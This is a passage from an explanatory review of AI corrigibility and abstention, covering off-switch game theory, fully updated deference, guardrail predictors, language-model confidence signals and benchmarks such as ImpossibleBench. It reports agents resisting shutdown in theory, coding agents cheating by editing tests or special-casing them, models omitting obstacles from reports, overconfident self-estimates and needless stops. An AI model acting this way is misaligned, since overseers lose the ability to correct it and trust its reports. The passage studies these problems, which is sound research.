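The value of deferring falls to 2 at *e* = 0.4, and above that error rate the robot does better by acting alone. At *e* = 0.5, deferring is worth 1 and her decision is no better than a coin toss, so the robot has no reason to preserve her ability to switch it off.

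Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a person who never errs is always at least as good as the alternatives, and strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the person can err, the possible gain and loss are equal, and the action is probably good, deferring helps only when the person's error rate is below the robot's own chance of being wrong. That means an error rate below 40% for a robot that is 60% sure, and below 1% for one that is 99% sure. A robot that is certain of the goal gains nothing by deferring, and does worse if the person might be wrong.

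Sometimes a robot shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car shouldn't let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. Making a robot as unsure of its goal as possible would also make it useless. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfect, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

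### The argument for correctable agents

Alignment researchers call an agent **corrigible** if it lets people correct it or switch it off. The case for making agents corrigible through uncertainty has five premises:

1. The agent's only aim is to give people what they want.
2. It is unsure what that is.
3. Its beliefs about what they want are sound, so that they allow for the truth and evidence moves them towards it.
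4. People's decisions to stop the agent are reliable enough to be worth following.
5. The agent has no better way to find out what people want.
6. Therefore, the agent serves its own aim best by letting people stop it.

Designers can satisfy premise 2 if they can satisfy premise 1, but nobody has a reliable way to satisfy premise 1. In the essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI objects that we don't know how to give a deep-learning system even a simple goal about the outside world. Stuart Russell, a co-author of both the inverse-reward and off-switch papers, replies there that this problem is specific to deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people program directly. His reply doesn't solve the problem for today's language-model agents, which get their aims from training.

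### When people are wrong or lack information

Premise 4 can fail even when people are very reliable. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers a digital assistant that might book a hotel for its user. The booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. Deferring to a user who never errs is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability *e*, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so the assistant does better to book without asking once *e* exceeds about 1.2%. Misheard replies or polite lies could easily make her answers misleading that often.

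Unlike deferring, asking has no downside for the assistant in this model, because it can ignore the answer. At an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel whatever the user said. An agent can therefore be willing to ask questions and still not let the user stop it.

An assistant that ignores a person's instructions may still serve her well if its beliefs are right. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and colleagues showing that an agent that acts on people's underlying preferences can do better for them than one that obeys their instructions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this behavior is desirable or a flaw. Neth answers that it depends on the agent's initial beliefs, and that these are probably as hard to specify correctly as a reward. Making the agent uncertain about its goal was attractive because it seemed to spare designers the problem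 of specifying a reward correctly.

Premise 4 can also fail because the agent knows something the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting some files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely.

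| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the user's best policy is to approve only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the version 1.0 code without asking and defers only about the other code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even when the user reasons perfectly.

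If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would approve only the matching combinations, for an average of 2, and it could defer every time. A coding agent therefore has good reason to explain what a command does when it requests approval. However, Garber and colleagues also found cases where giving the person more information, or allowing only limited communication, made the best assistant defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this kind shuts down when it should, but only under strict conditions. For example, the agent must know everything the person has observed, and she must never request a shutdown needlessly.

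### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can make premise 3 false. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, an agent can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the agent believes the risky option is worth either 2 or 54.

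The faulty agent is uncertain, but both values it considers are higher than 1. Nothing the person says about which case applies can persuade it to choose the safe option, and a shutdown order doesn't work either. The loss of 50 happens in 5% of runs and lowers the average by 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2 in a run, the average result is negative whatever she does.

Carey then considers an agent hard-coded to obey shutdown orders, whatever it believes. The person can order the safe option and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can avoid situations where the switch works, it will, and the average becomes negative again.

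The off-switch game theorems assume that the agent's beliefs are right, so they don't apply to this agent. That is a serious weakness, since people want an off switch mainly in case the designers have made a mistake. Carey argues for a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify, so it would still work if the rest of the system were badly wrong. The agent must also have no incentive to remove the module.

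### When the agent has learned all it can

The **problem of fully updated deference** concerns premise 5. In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about the goal only from whether the person presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

The page *updated deference* on the forum LessWrong describes an agent with three possible goals. If the goals are equally likely, and pursuing one achieves 1 if it is the right one and 0 otherwise, guessing achieves 1/3 on average. If people would achieve 0.5 on their own, the agent prefers to let them switch it off rather than guess. But if it can keep running and watch people until it knows which goal is right, it can then achieve nearly 1. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist being switched off while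 it is still uncertain.

Designers probably can't prevent this by making the agent believe that it can't learn the goal by watching people. If people's behaviour has nothing to do with the goal, the agent has no reason to defer to them. If instead their behaviour does fairly well under all the possible goals, the agent can probably find something that does even better under all of them.

An agent that learned the right goal could do a lot of good without an off switch. The danger is that it might learn thoroughly and still reach the wrong goal. The 2022 essay imagines an agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to stop it, it asks what their favourite colour is and carries on.

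Russell replied that an agent could be so sure of such a bad goal only if its designers had ruled out every reasonable alternative. He added that a small error might not matter much, because if the agent's goal were close enough to secure at least 99.9% of the possible value, people would probably still do far better than they could alone. He also argued that an uncertain agent would act cautiously and ask permission, even to continue observing, unless it knew that observing was harmless.

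Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible. He expects that average to be disastrously far from human values under any learning rule people can currently write. In his view, a perfect rule would make the agent do the right thing but still wouldn't let people switch it off.

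The essay concludes that it matters most whether an agent could end up with a wrong model of what people want that they can't correct. This happens in a simple case, Carey's sign error, so uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe to correct. Uncertainty can still help while learning what people want takes a lot of effort. In the example with +10 and −10, deferring to someone with a 5% error rate is worth 5.5, and finding out the answer independently is worth 6 minus the effort it takes, measured in the same units. The agent should defer if that effort is more than 0.5. But this reason to defer weakens as agents become better at learning what people want, which is also when mistakes about the goal could do the most harm.

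Several proposals therefore don't rely on uncertainty alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet a standard set of five criteria for corrigibility in all the worlds it considers, so it uses separate safety rewards that take absolute priority over the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also gives shutdown commands strict priority, but keeps uncertainty as a reason to defer on other matters. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), more optimistically, argues that an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences would have a reason not to defy an explicit request, even if the results were otherwise the same. Under these proposals, designers have less to instil than the whole of human values, but they still have to instil the priority or the respect correctly.

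### Predictors without a stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that has no goals of its own and therefore no reason to resist being switched off. It estimates the probabilities of answers to questions, and can serve as a guardrail that blocks another agent's action when the predicted risk of harm is too high.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want a guardrail to consider every plausible interpretation of a safety instruction. Suppose an instruction forbids deleting "data that customers need", and there is a 10% chance that this includes an archive. If deleting the archive is certainly harmful under that reading and harmless otherwise, the risk of harm is 10%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the deletion. If the chance were only one in a million, the guardrail would allow the deletion,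 but a rule based on the worst case would still block it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue formally for the safety of a predictor trained on a fixed dataset and never rewarded for the effects of its answers. They propose that the dataset record most text as something a person said, so that the predictor treats human goals as facts to explain rather than adopting them. The predictor withholds an answer if giving it would multiply the odds of harm by too much compared with abstaining. Raising the risk from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten, while raising it from 5% to 6% multiplies them by only about 1.2. The predictor is therefore more willing to answer when abstaining is already dangerous.

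Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and *C* is the factor by which training could increase that share by accident. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the limit would be one in a million. They argue that both numbers are small. However, they describe requirements for a system rather than a finished design.

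The proof covers harm that would require many coordinated errors, such as those a hidden goal might produce. It doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor. The framework also assumes realizability and estimates harm from the available data, so the guardrail could miss a hazard that the data don't reveal.

### Competence and goals

Bengio and colleagues treat intelligence and the pursuit of goals as separate properties. Whether an agent knows its own competence is also separate from whether it has the right goal. Chow's rule uses the probability that an action is "right", where "right" could mean that the action achieves the agent's goal or that it gives people what they want.

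Suppose a coding agent takes "clean up the old database" to mean dropping every table that nobody has read for a year. In tests, it does this correctly 99% of the time, and it reports a confidence of 0.99, so it is well calibrated about its ability to do the job. But there is a 30% chance that the developer needs those tables for an audit. The probability that she gets what she wants is then about 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.69, well below the 0.95 required in the earlier deletion example, so the agent shouldn't start.

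An agent with the wrong goal would pursue it more effectively if it knew its own competence better, because it would avoid only the attempts that were likely to fail. The CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right could have known its exact chance of reaching the wall and still had no reason to ask for help as it passed the coin. Knowing what people want isn't enough either. The forum post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* notes that even a permanently misaligned agent would try to learn this, because the knowledge is useful for its own goals.

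## Language models that decline a question or a task

A language model can decline the tasks it would fail only if it can identify them. Researchers use four main signals for this, and all of them can mislead.

### Four signals of what a model knows

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the **token probabilities** of A, B, C and D can serve as its confidence in each answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. In 2023, OpenAI compared GPT-4's token probabilities with its accuracy. The two matched well after pretraining, when the model had only learned to predict text, but less well after reinforcement learning.

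*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to correct a model's probabilities when they are systematically too high or too low. Pretraining penalizes the model for giving a low probability to the text that actually comes next, and rescaling the probabilities reduces that penalty. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers instead, so it doesn't guarantee this correction.

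Token probabilities also depend on wording. A model with high confidence in a fact may divide its probability among several phrasings of it. Some services don't provide these probabilities. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, queried five open-weight models through a cloud service that returned none.

A second signal is **agreement across samples**. The user asks the same question several times and checks whether the answers mean the same thing. According to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), this takes about ten times as much computation. It also fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and drew three extra answers to each. One model made nine errors, and in four cases all three extra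 answers supported the error. The other made eight errors, and this happened in two cases.

**Stated confidence** is the number a model gives when asked how sure it is. Meyer and colleagues found that it distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence scored 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models, and agreement scored 0.765 and 0.790. But when Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence question without changing its meaning, between 4% and 9% of the same answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so an agent that acted only above that threshold would change its decision on those answers.

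Small models did worse at giving confidence scores. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five models with at most seven billion parameters. Slightly different prompts produced scores that barely correlated, yet the scores looked well calibrated because they clustered around the model's average accuracy. Agreement among a model's sampled answers looked worse calibrated but was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones.

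The fourth signal comes from a model's **internal activations**, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a question. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model will answer correctly. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether sampled answers would disagree. The probes became informative about 7% of the way through the layers for factual questions and about 28% for reasoning problems. Probes require access to the model's activations, and a probe trained on one kind of question may not work on another. The model's answer may also not reflect the information in its activations. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to say when it isn't.

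Most users see none of these signals and can judge an answer only by its wording. Sadi and colleagues scored the five models' answers to factual questions and found that 75.3% of the wrong ones contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but wording predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

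### Current models on questions and conjectures

Some 2026 models state confidence levels that match their accuracy quite closely, at least on familiar kinds of work. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), models labelled texts and stated their confidence. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was about seven percentage points for Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5, and more than 15 points for each of the other 16 language models.

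*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a similar contrast among agents that answer questions from evidence. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. When the evidence was buried, its accuracy at that confidence level fell to 88.9%, while its average confidence was still 93.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers on clean evidence a confidence of at least 90%, averaging 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. In the earlier deletion example, where the penalty is 100 for an error and 5 for abstaining, answers like these would pass the 0.95 threshold and incur an average penalty of 17 each.

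Open research problems are a harder test. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave its chances for each one, then worked on them for almost three weeks. The researchers removed problems that had already been solved or had no clear answer, which left 87.

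| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's estimates add up to about 54 solutions, but it found nine. A forecaster who said 50% every time would have had a smaller average squared error. The model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of the problem for a full proof. In the one case it rated at 90%, it reduced the conjecture to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

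The ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance (23.5%) and 7.1% of the rest, so someone with a limited budget would have done well to start with those 17. The gap between the stated chances and actual success partly reflects how Khaitan and colleagues chose the problems. A model that picks whatever it rates most highly will tend to pick what it overrates, as offline reinforcement learners do, and an agent that chooses its own work would have the same problem.

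### Predicting success on a whole task

An agent has to estimate whether a long series of steps will succeed. Suppose a coding agent gets each step right 98% of the time and a task takes 50 steps. If it can't repair its mistakes, it will complete only 36% of such tasks, so it can be justifiably confident in each step and still be likely to fail the task.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks that required changes to several files. A second copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success at various points.

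| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate after the work was finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell during the work by almost the same amount on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. The drop therefore doesn't show a growing awareness of trouble, and an agent that gave up when its confidence dropped would abandon good work about as often as bad. The reviewing copy's confidence rose again once it saw a finished change to the code, probably because the change looked plausible.

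Estimates made before any work began were slightly better at picking out the tasks that would succeed, though with 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped more. For example, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix for a library catalogue an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to find problems noticed that a later step would still drop the new field and gave the fix a 25% chance, and it did fail. For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, looking for bugs lowered all the estimates by about the same amount and didn't help distinguish good work from bad.

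Consulting several models didn't solve the problem either. Before work began, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found the opposite drift on another set of programming tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, they report that Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In that experiment the agent rated its own progress, whereas Kaddour and colleagues prompted an observer to look for signs of confusion. The direction of the drift may therefore depend on who is asked and how, which is another reason not to use the drift as a stopping rule.

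Overconfidence also seems to get worse on harder tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models predict their success on tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41. In one run from *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents doing AI research, the agent described its pipeline as in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline it was trying to beat.

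If a model is consistently too confident, a designer can lower its stated confidence to match its past success rate. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, tried this with the confidence that Gemma 4 31B stated at every step of 201 customer-service tasks. The correction made the stated confidence much more accurate as a probability but left the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, almost unchanged. The corrected forecasts were barely better than predicting the average success rate for every task. Recalibration can stop an agent from taking on too many tasks, but it can't help the agent identify which ones to decline.

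Designers can also use low confidence to trigger more thought. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, had agents reconsider any step where their stated confidence fell below a threshold. Success rose from 63.6% to 74.3% on household tasks in a text simulation, and from 29.3% to 42.9% on a simulated shopping site. But reconsidering often raised the agent's confidence more in runs that later failed than in runs that succeeded, so an agent may need a limit on how often it can dismiss its own doubts.

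Barkan and colleagues tested how models use these estimates when failure loses them money. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out. The model had an even chance of being able to do each task. Accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average, while a model that knew exactly which tasks it could do would average 50 cents per contract.

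All the models chose more or less rationally given their own estimates, but they did badly because those estimates were too high. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures and earned about nothing. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling the tasks apart.

Barkan and colleagues also point out that better self-knowledge could be dangerous. A failed step in a cyberattack can alert the victim, so an agent that can predict which steps will fail would be more useful to an attacker.

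### Questions that have no good answer

In most of these experiments, the model has to state its confidence as a number. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), tests whether models decline to answer without being asked how sure they are. It mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, more than 35,000 in total, from 20 datasets. The unanswerable ones include questions that nobody can answer yet, that have false premises, that concern events after the model's training, that are matters of opinion, or that lack necessary information. One example is a question about how much of a drug to give a dog, which includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

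For three of the datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues took ordinary mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained, and its judgments matched people's on 88% of a sample. A reply counted as abstaining if it expressed doubt, asked for clarification or pointed out what was missing, so "abstain" has a broader meaning here than in Chow's rule.

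The 20 models abstained almost every time on one set of questions with no known answer, and almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models did no better. Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often.

Two models trained to reason declined to answer 24% less often on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even on mathematics, where they had improved most. Longer reasoning made one of them more accurate on answerable problems, but no better, and sometimes worse, at recognizing unanswerable ones. Often the model wrote in its reasoning that something was missing, then made up the missing fact and gave a definite answer.

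These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the five that Sadi and colleagues tested in May 2026 had similar trouble. The researchers used 142 questions, each in a complete version and a version without its subject. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the subject was missing, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer 33.7% of the time, with individual models ranging from 31.7% to 35.9%. They answered the rest of the time, and only 5.7% of those answers mentioned an assumption or a missing detail.

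Holding back on a third of the prompts reduced wrong answers only from 38.5% to 34.5% of all prompts, while correct answers fell from 59.9% to 31.8%. Some of the shortened questions still contained enough clues to answer, so some guesses were reasonable.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because the usual tests reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

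Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40. The first model declines to answer those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on all of them and scores 70 on average, so it ranks higher even though it gives 30 wrong answers.

The remedy they propose is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then earns more than abstaining when

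*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0, which is the same as *p* > *t*.

The penalty is 3 for *t* = 0.75 (the paper gives 2, but the formula gives 3) and 9 for *t* = 0.9. With a penalty of 3, the model that always guesses scores 70 − 90 = −20, and the one that abstains when unsure scores 60. This is Chow's rule with losses measured in exam points. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 point and an error loses 1/(1 − *t*), so the threshold is 1 − (1 − *t*), or *t*.

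Kalai and colleagues also explain where models' false beliefs come from. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. They prove that a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But they argue that such errors aren't inevitable after further training, because a system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make any.

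*AbstentionBench* provides some evidence for the incentive argument. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of one model saved after each stage of training. The model abstained less often after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. However, an earlier stage, in which the model only imitated example answers and was not scored as right or wrong, had already sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing details. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples contained too few questions of that kind. Scoring therefore seems to be one of several causes of reduced abstention.

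The proposal has other limits, some of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It treats all errors as equally bad, although a wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong birthday. It also doesn't address ambiguous requests, because the grader judges the answer against the question as written. And if the penalty is too high, even a useful model scores best by not answering. With *t* = 0.99, this is true of a model that has a 95% chance of being right on every question.

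A stated target also depends on the accuracy of the model's confidence estimates. If GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had attempted only the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would have gained 4 points for 4 right answers and lost 39 for 13 wrong ones, for a score of −35. Declining all of them would have scored 0. Including the penalty in training is more promising, because training would then penalize the model's overconfidence and the model could learn to correct it.

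### Training a model to expect failure

Several groups have trained models to report their chances of success more accurately. A simple way to do this is to subtract from the model's reward the squared difference between its stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance is 0.3, stating 0.9 gives an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. Stating 0.3 gives the lowest possible average penalty, 0.21.

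*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent's stated confidence according to whether the task eventually succeeded. On household tasks, the agent's early estimates became useful for sorting tasks, and it completed as many tasks as before. The agent learned which tasks it tends to fail, but it didn't clearly learn to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Results on a shopping site were inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded there.

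An agent trained this way could decline a kind of database migration that it usually gets wrong, but it might not notice when a migration of a kind it usually gets right has started badly. The training rewards the agent for accurate estimates rather than for declining, so someone still has to set the threshold at which it stops.

### Tasks that no honest method can complete

A coding agent may know that it can't complete a task as instructed and still be able to make it look complete. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents do this. They changed the automatic tests for standard programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For instance, the instructions might ask for a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The agents were told to follow the instructions and leave the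 tests alone, so any program that passed was proof of cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tests in large software projects when one expected result was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On small, self-contained programs with one wrong result, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the test and returned the expected result, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded. Automatic monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on small programs but only 42% to 65% of it in large projects.

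A prompt that told the agent to stop and explain any flawed test cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on small programs with contradictory tests. In large projects, strict wording reduced it only from 66% to 54%.

Giving the agent a way to decline worked much better there. In the main experiment, an agent whose program failed the tests received the results and had to try again. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the task by flagging it for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Some of the cheating apparently happened because the agent had no accepted way to decline, even though its instructions told it to stop.

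Current models cheat at very different rates. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These results show that low rates are achievable and that two models from the same company can differ widely. They don't show how much any company has improved since *ImpossibleBench*, which used different scenarios.

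An agent that avoids cheating can still leave the user misinformed. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that these models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Declining part of a task includes telling the user, because if an agent can't find the list of tables to keep and quietly cleans up only part of a database, the developer may think the job is done.

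Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires a model to fail a task honestly rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026). Suppose a coding agent has to erase an archive by Friday but lacks permission, and it finds an administrator's password in a settings file. Under the draft, it would have to leave the archive alone, even if the company then missed its legal deadline. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published the document in September 2026, so the draft's effect on models is unknown. The company plans a revised version to guide development from 2027.

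### Refusing work that the model could have done

A model that can decline questions will sometimes do so unnecessarily, though this seems to be rare on plain questions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when models declined to answer, they were usually right to. In Sadi and colleagues' study, the models left only 12 of 710 complete questions unanswered, and most of those 12 referred to multiple-choice options that the test had left out.

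Agents sometimes hold back needlessly. In *AgentAbstain*, Claude Opus 4.7 was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at restraint but worse on tasks that called for action. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' estimates of their own success fell as they worked, which could also cause needless stops. Three quarters of the way through its tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated a 17% chance of success on average, but 27% of the tasks succeeded. A rule that stopped any task with an estimate below 20% would have cut off much of the successful work.

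Some apparent overcaution is useful, though. In the contract experiment, a model that maximized expected profit would have accepted any task it estimated a better than even chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline many more contracts than its estimates justified. Those estimates were too high, so its reluctance to take risks partly offset the error and increased its earnings. A developer who trained away the reluctance without first correcting the estimates would make the model worse at choosing tasks.

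Giving agents a clear way to stop doesn't have to make them much less useful. When Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a task for a person, the agents' performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly.

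## Language-model agents that ask what the user wants

Declining makes sense when nobody can supply what the agent lacks. If the only problem is an ambiguous instruction, the user can usually clarify it in a few words, and the agent can then finish the task. But each question takes the user's time and attention, so the agent has to decide which questions are worth asking.

### What a question is worth

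Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to "delete the old database". The company has two old databases, a test copy and an archive of past orders, and the agent estimates a 90% chance that she means the test copy. Deleting the right one is worth 10, deleting the wrong one is worth −100, and leaving both alone is worth 0.

If the agent deletes the test copy without asking, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so it would do better to leave both alone. If it asks and she answers correctly, it gets the full 10. Asking is therefore better than leaving both alone by 10, or by 9 if interrupting her carries a penalty of 1.

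The table adds two cases in which both databases have good backups, so a wrong deletion costs only 2.

| Chance she means the test copy | Cost of a wrong deletion | Best value without asking | Value of the question | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 90% | 2 | 8.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 2 | 9.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The agent is equally unsure in the first two rows, but the question is worth about eight times as much in the first. A question can also be worth nothing, however unsure the agent is. For example, if the agent has to update the backup software first whichever database she means, it can do that before asking.

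Users also sometimes give wrong answers. Suppose the developer misreads one question in 20 and picks the wrong database. The value of asking in the first row then falls from 10 to about 8. If she answers "the archive", which the agent thought unlikely, there is only a 68% chance that she means the archive. Deleting it would have an expected value of about −25, so the agent should check again before acting on a surprising answer.

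Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this reasoning into a procedure for language models:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It works out *V*(now), the expected value of the best action under those probabilities.
3. It writes several questions, each with a short list of possible answers. For each answer, it estimates the probability of hearing it, revises its beliefs as if it had, and works out the value of the best action then.
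4. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a net value above zero.

The net value of a question is

(sum over answers of *P*(answer) × *V*(after that answer)) − *V*(now) − cost of asking.

A common alternative is for the agent to keep asking until its confidence passes a fixed threshold. Dong and colleagues tested this with a version of Twenty Questions in which identifying one of 100 animals was worth 1 point and diagnosing one of 15 diseases was worth 10, so a single threshold couldn't be right for both. When each question deducted 0.01 points, their method scored 14.14 and the best threshold scored 11.49. They also tested their method on choosing flights and on shopping from vague instructions. Across 20 combinations of task and question penalty, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18.

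The method still relies on the model's own probabilities, which are often too high. In the first row of the table, an agent that was wrongly 99.5% confident would calculate that deleting at once was worth 9.45. Asking would then seem to add only 0.55, less than the penalty for asking, so the agent would delete, even though the true expected value of doing so was −1.

### When the user can correct the agent afterwards

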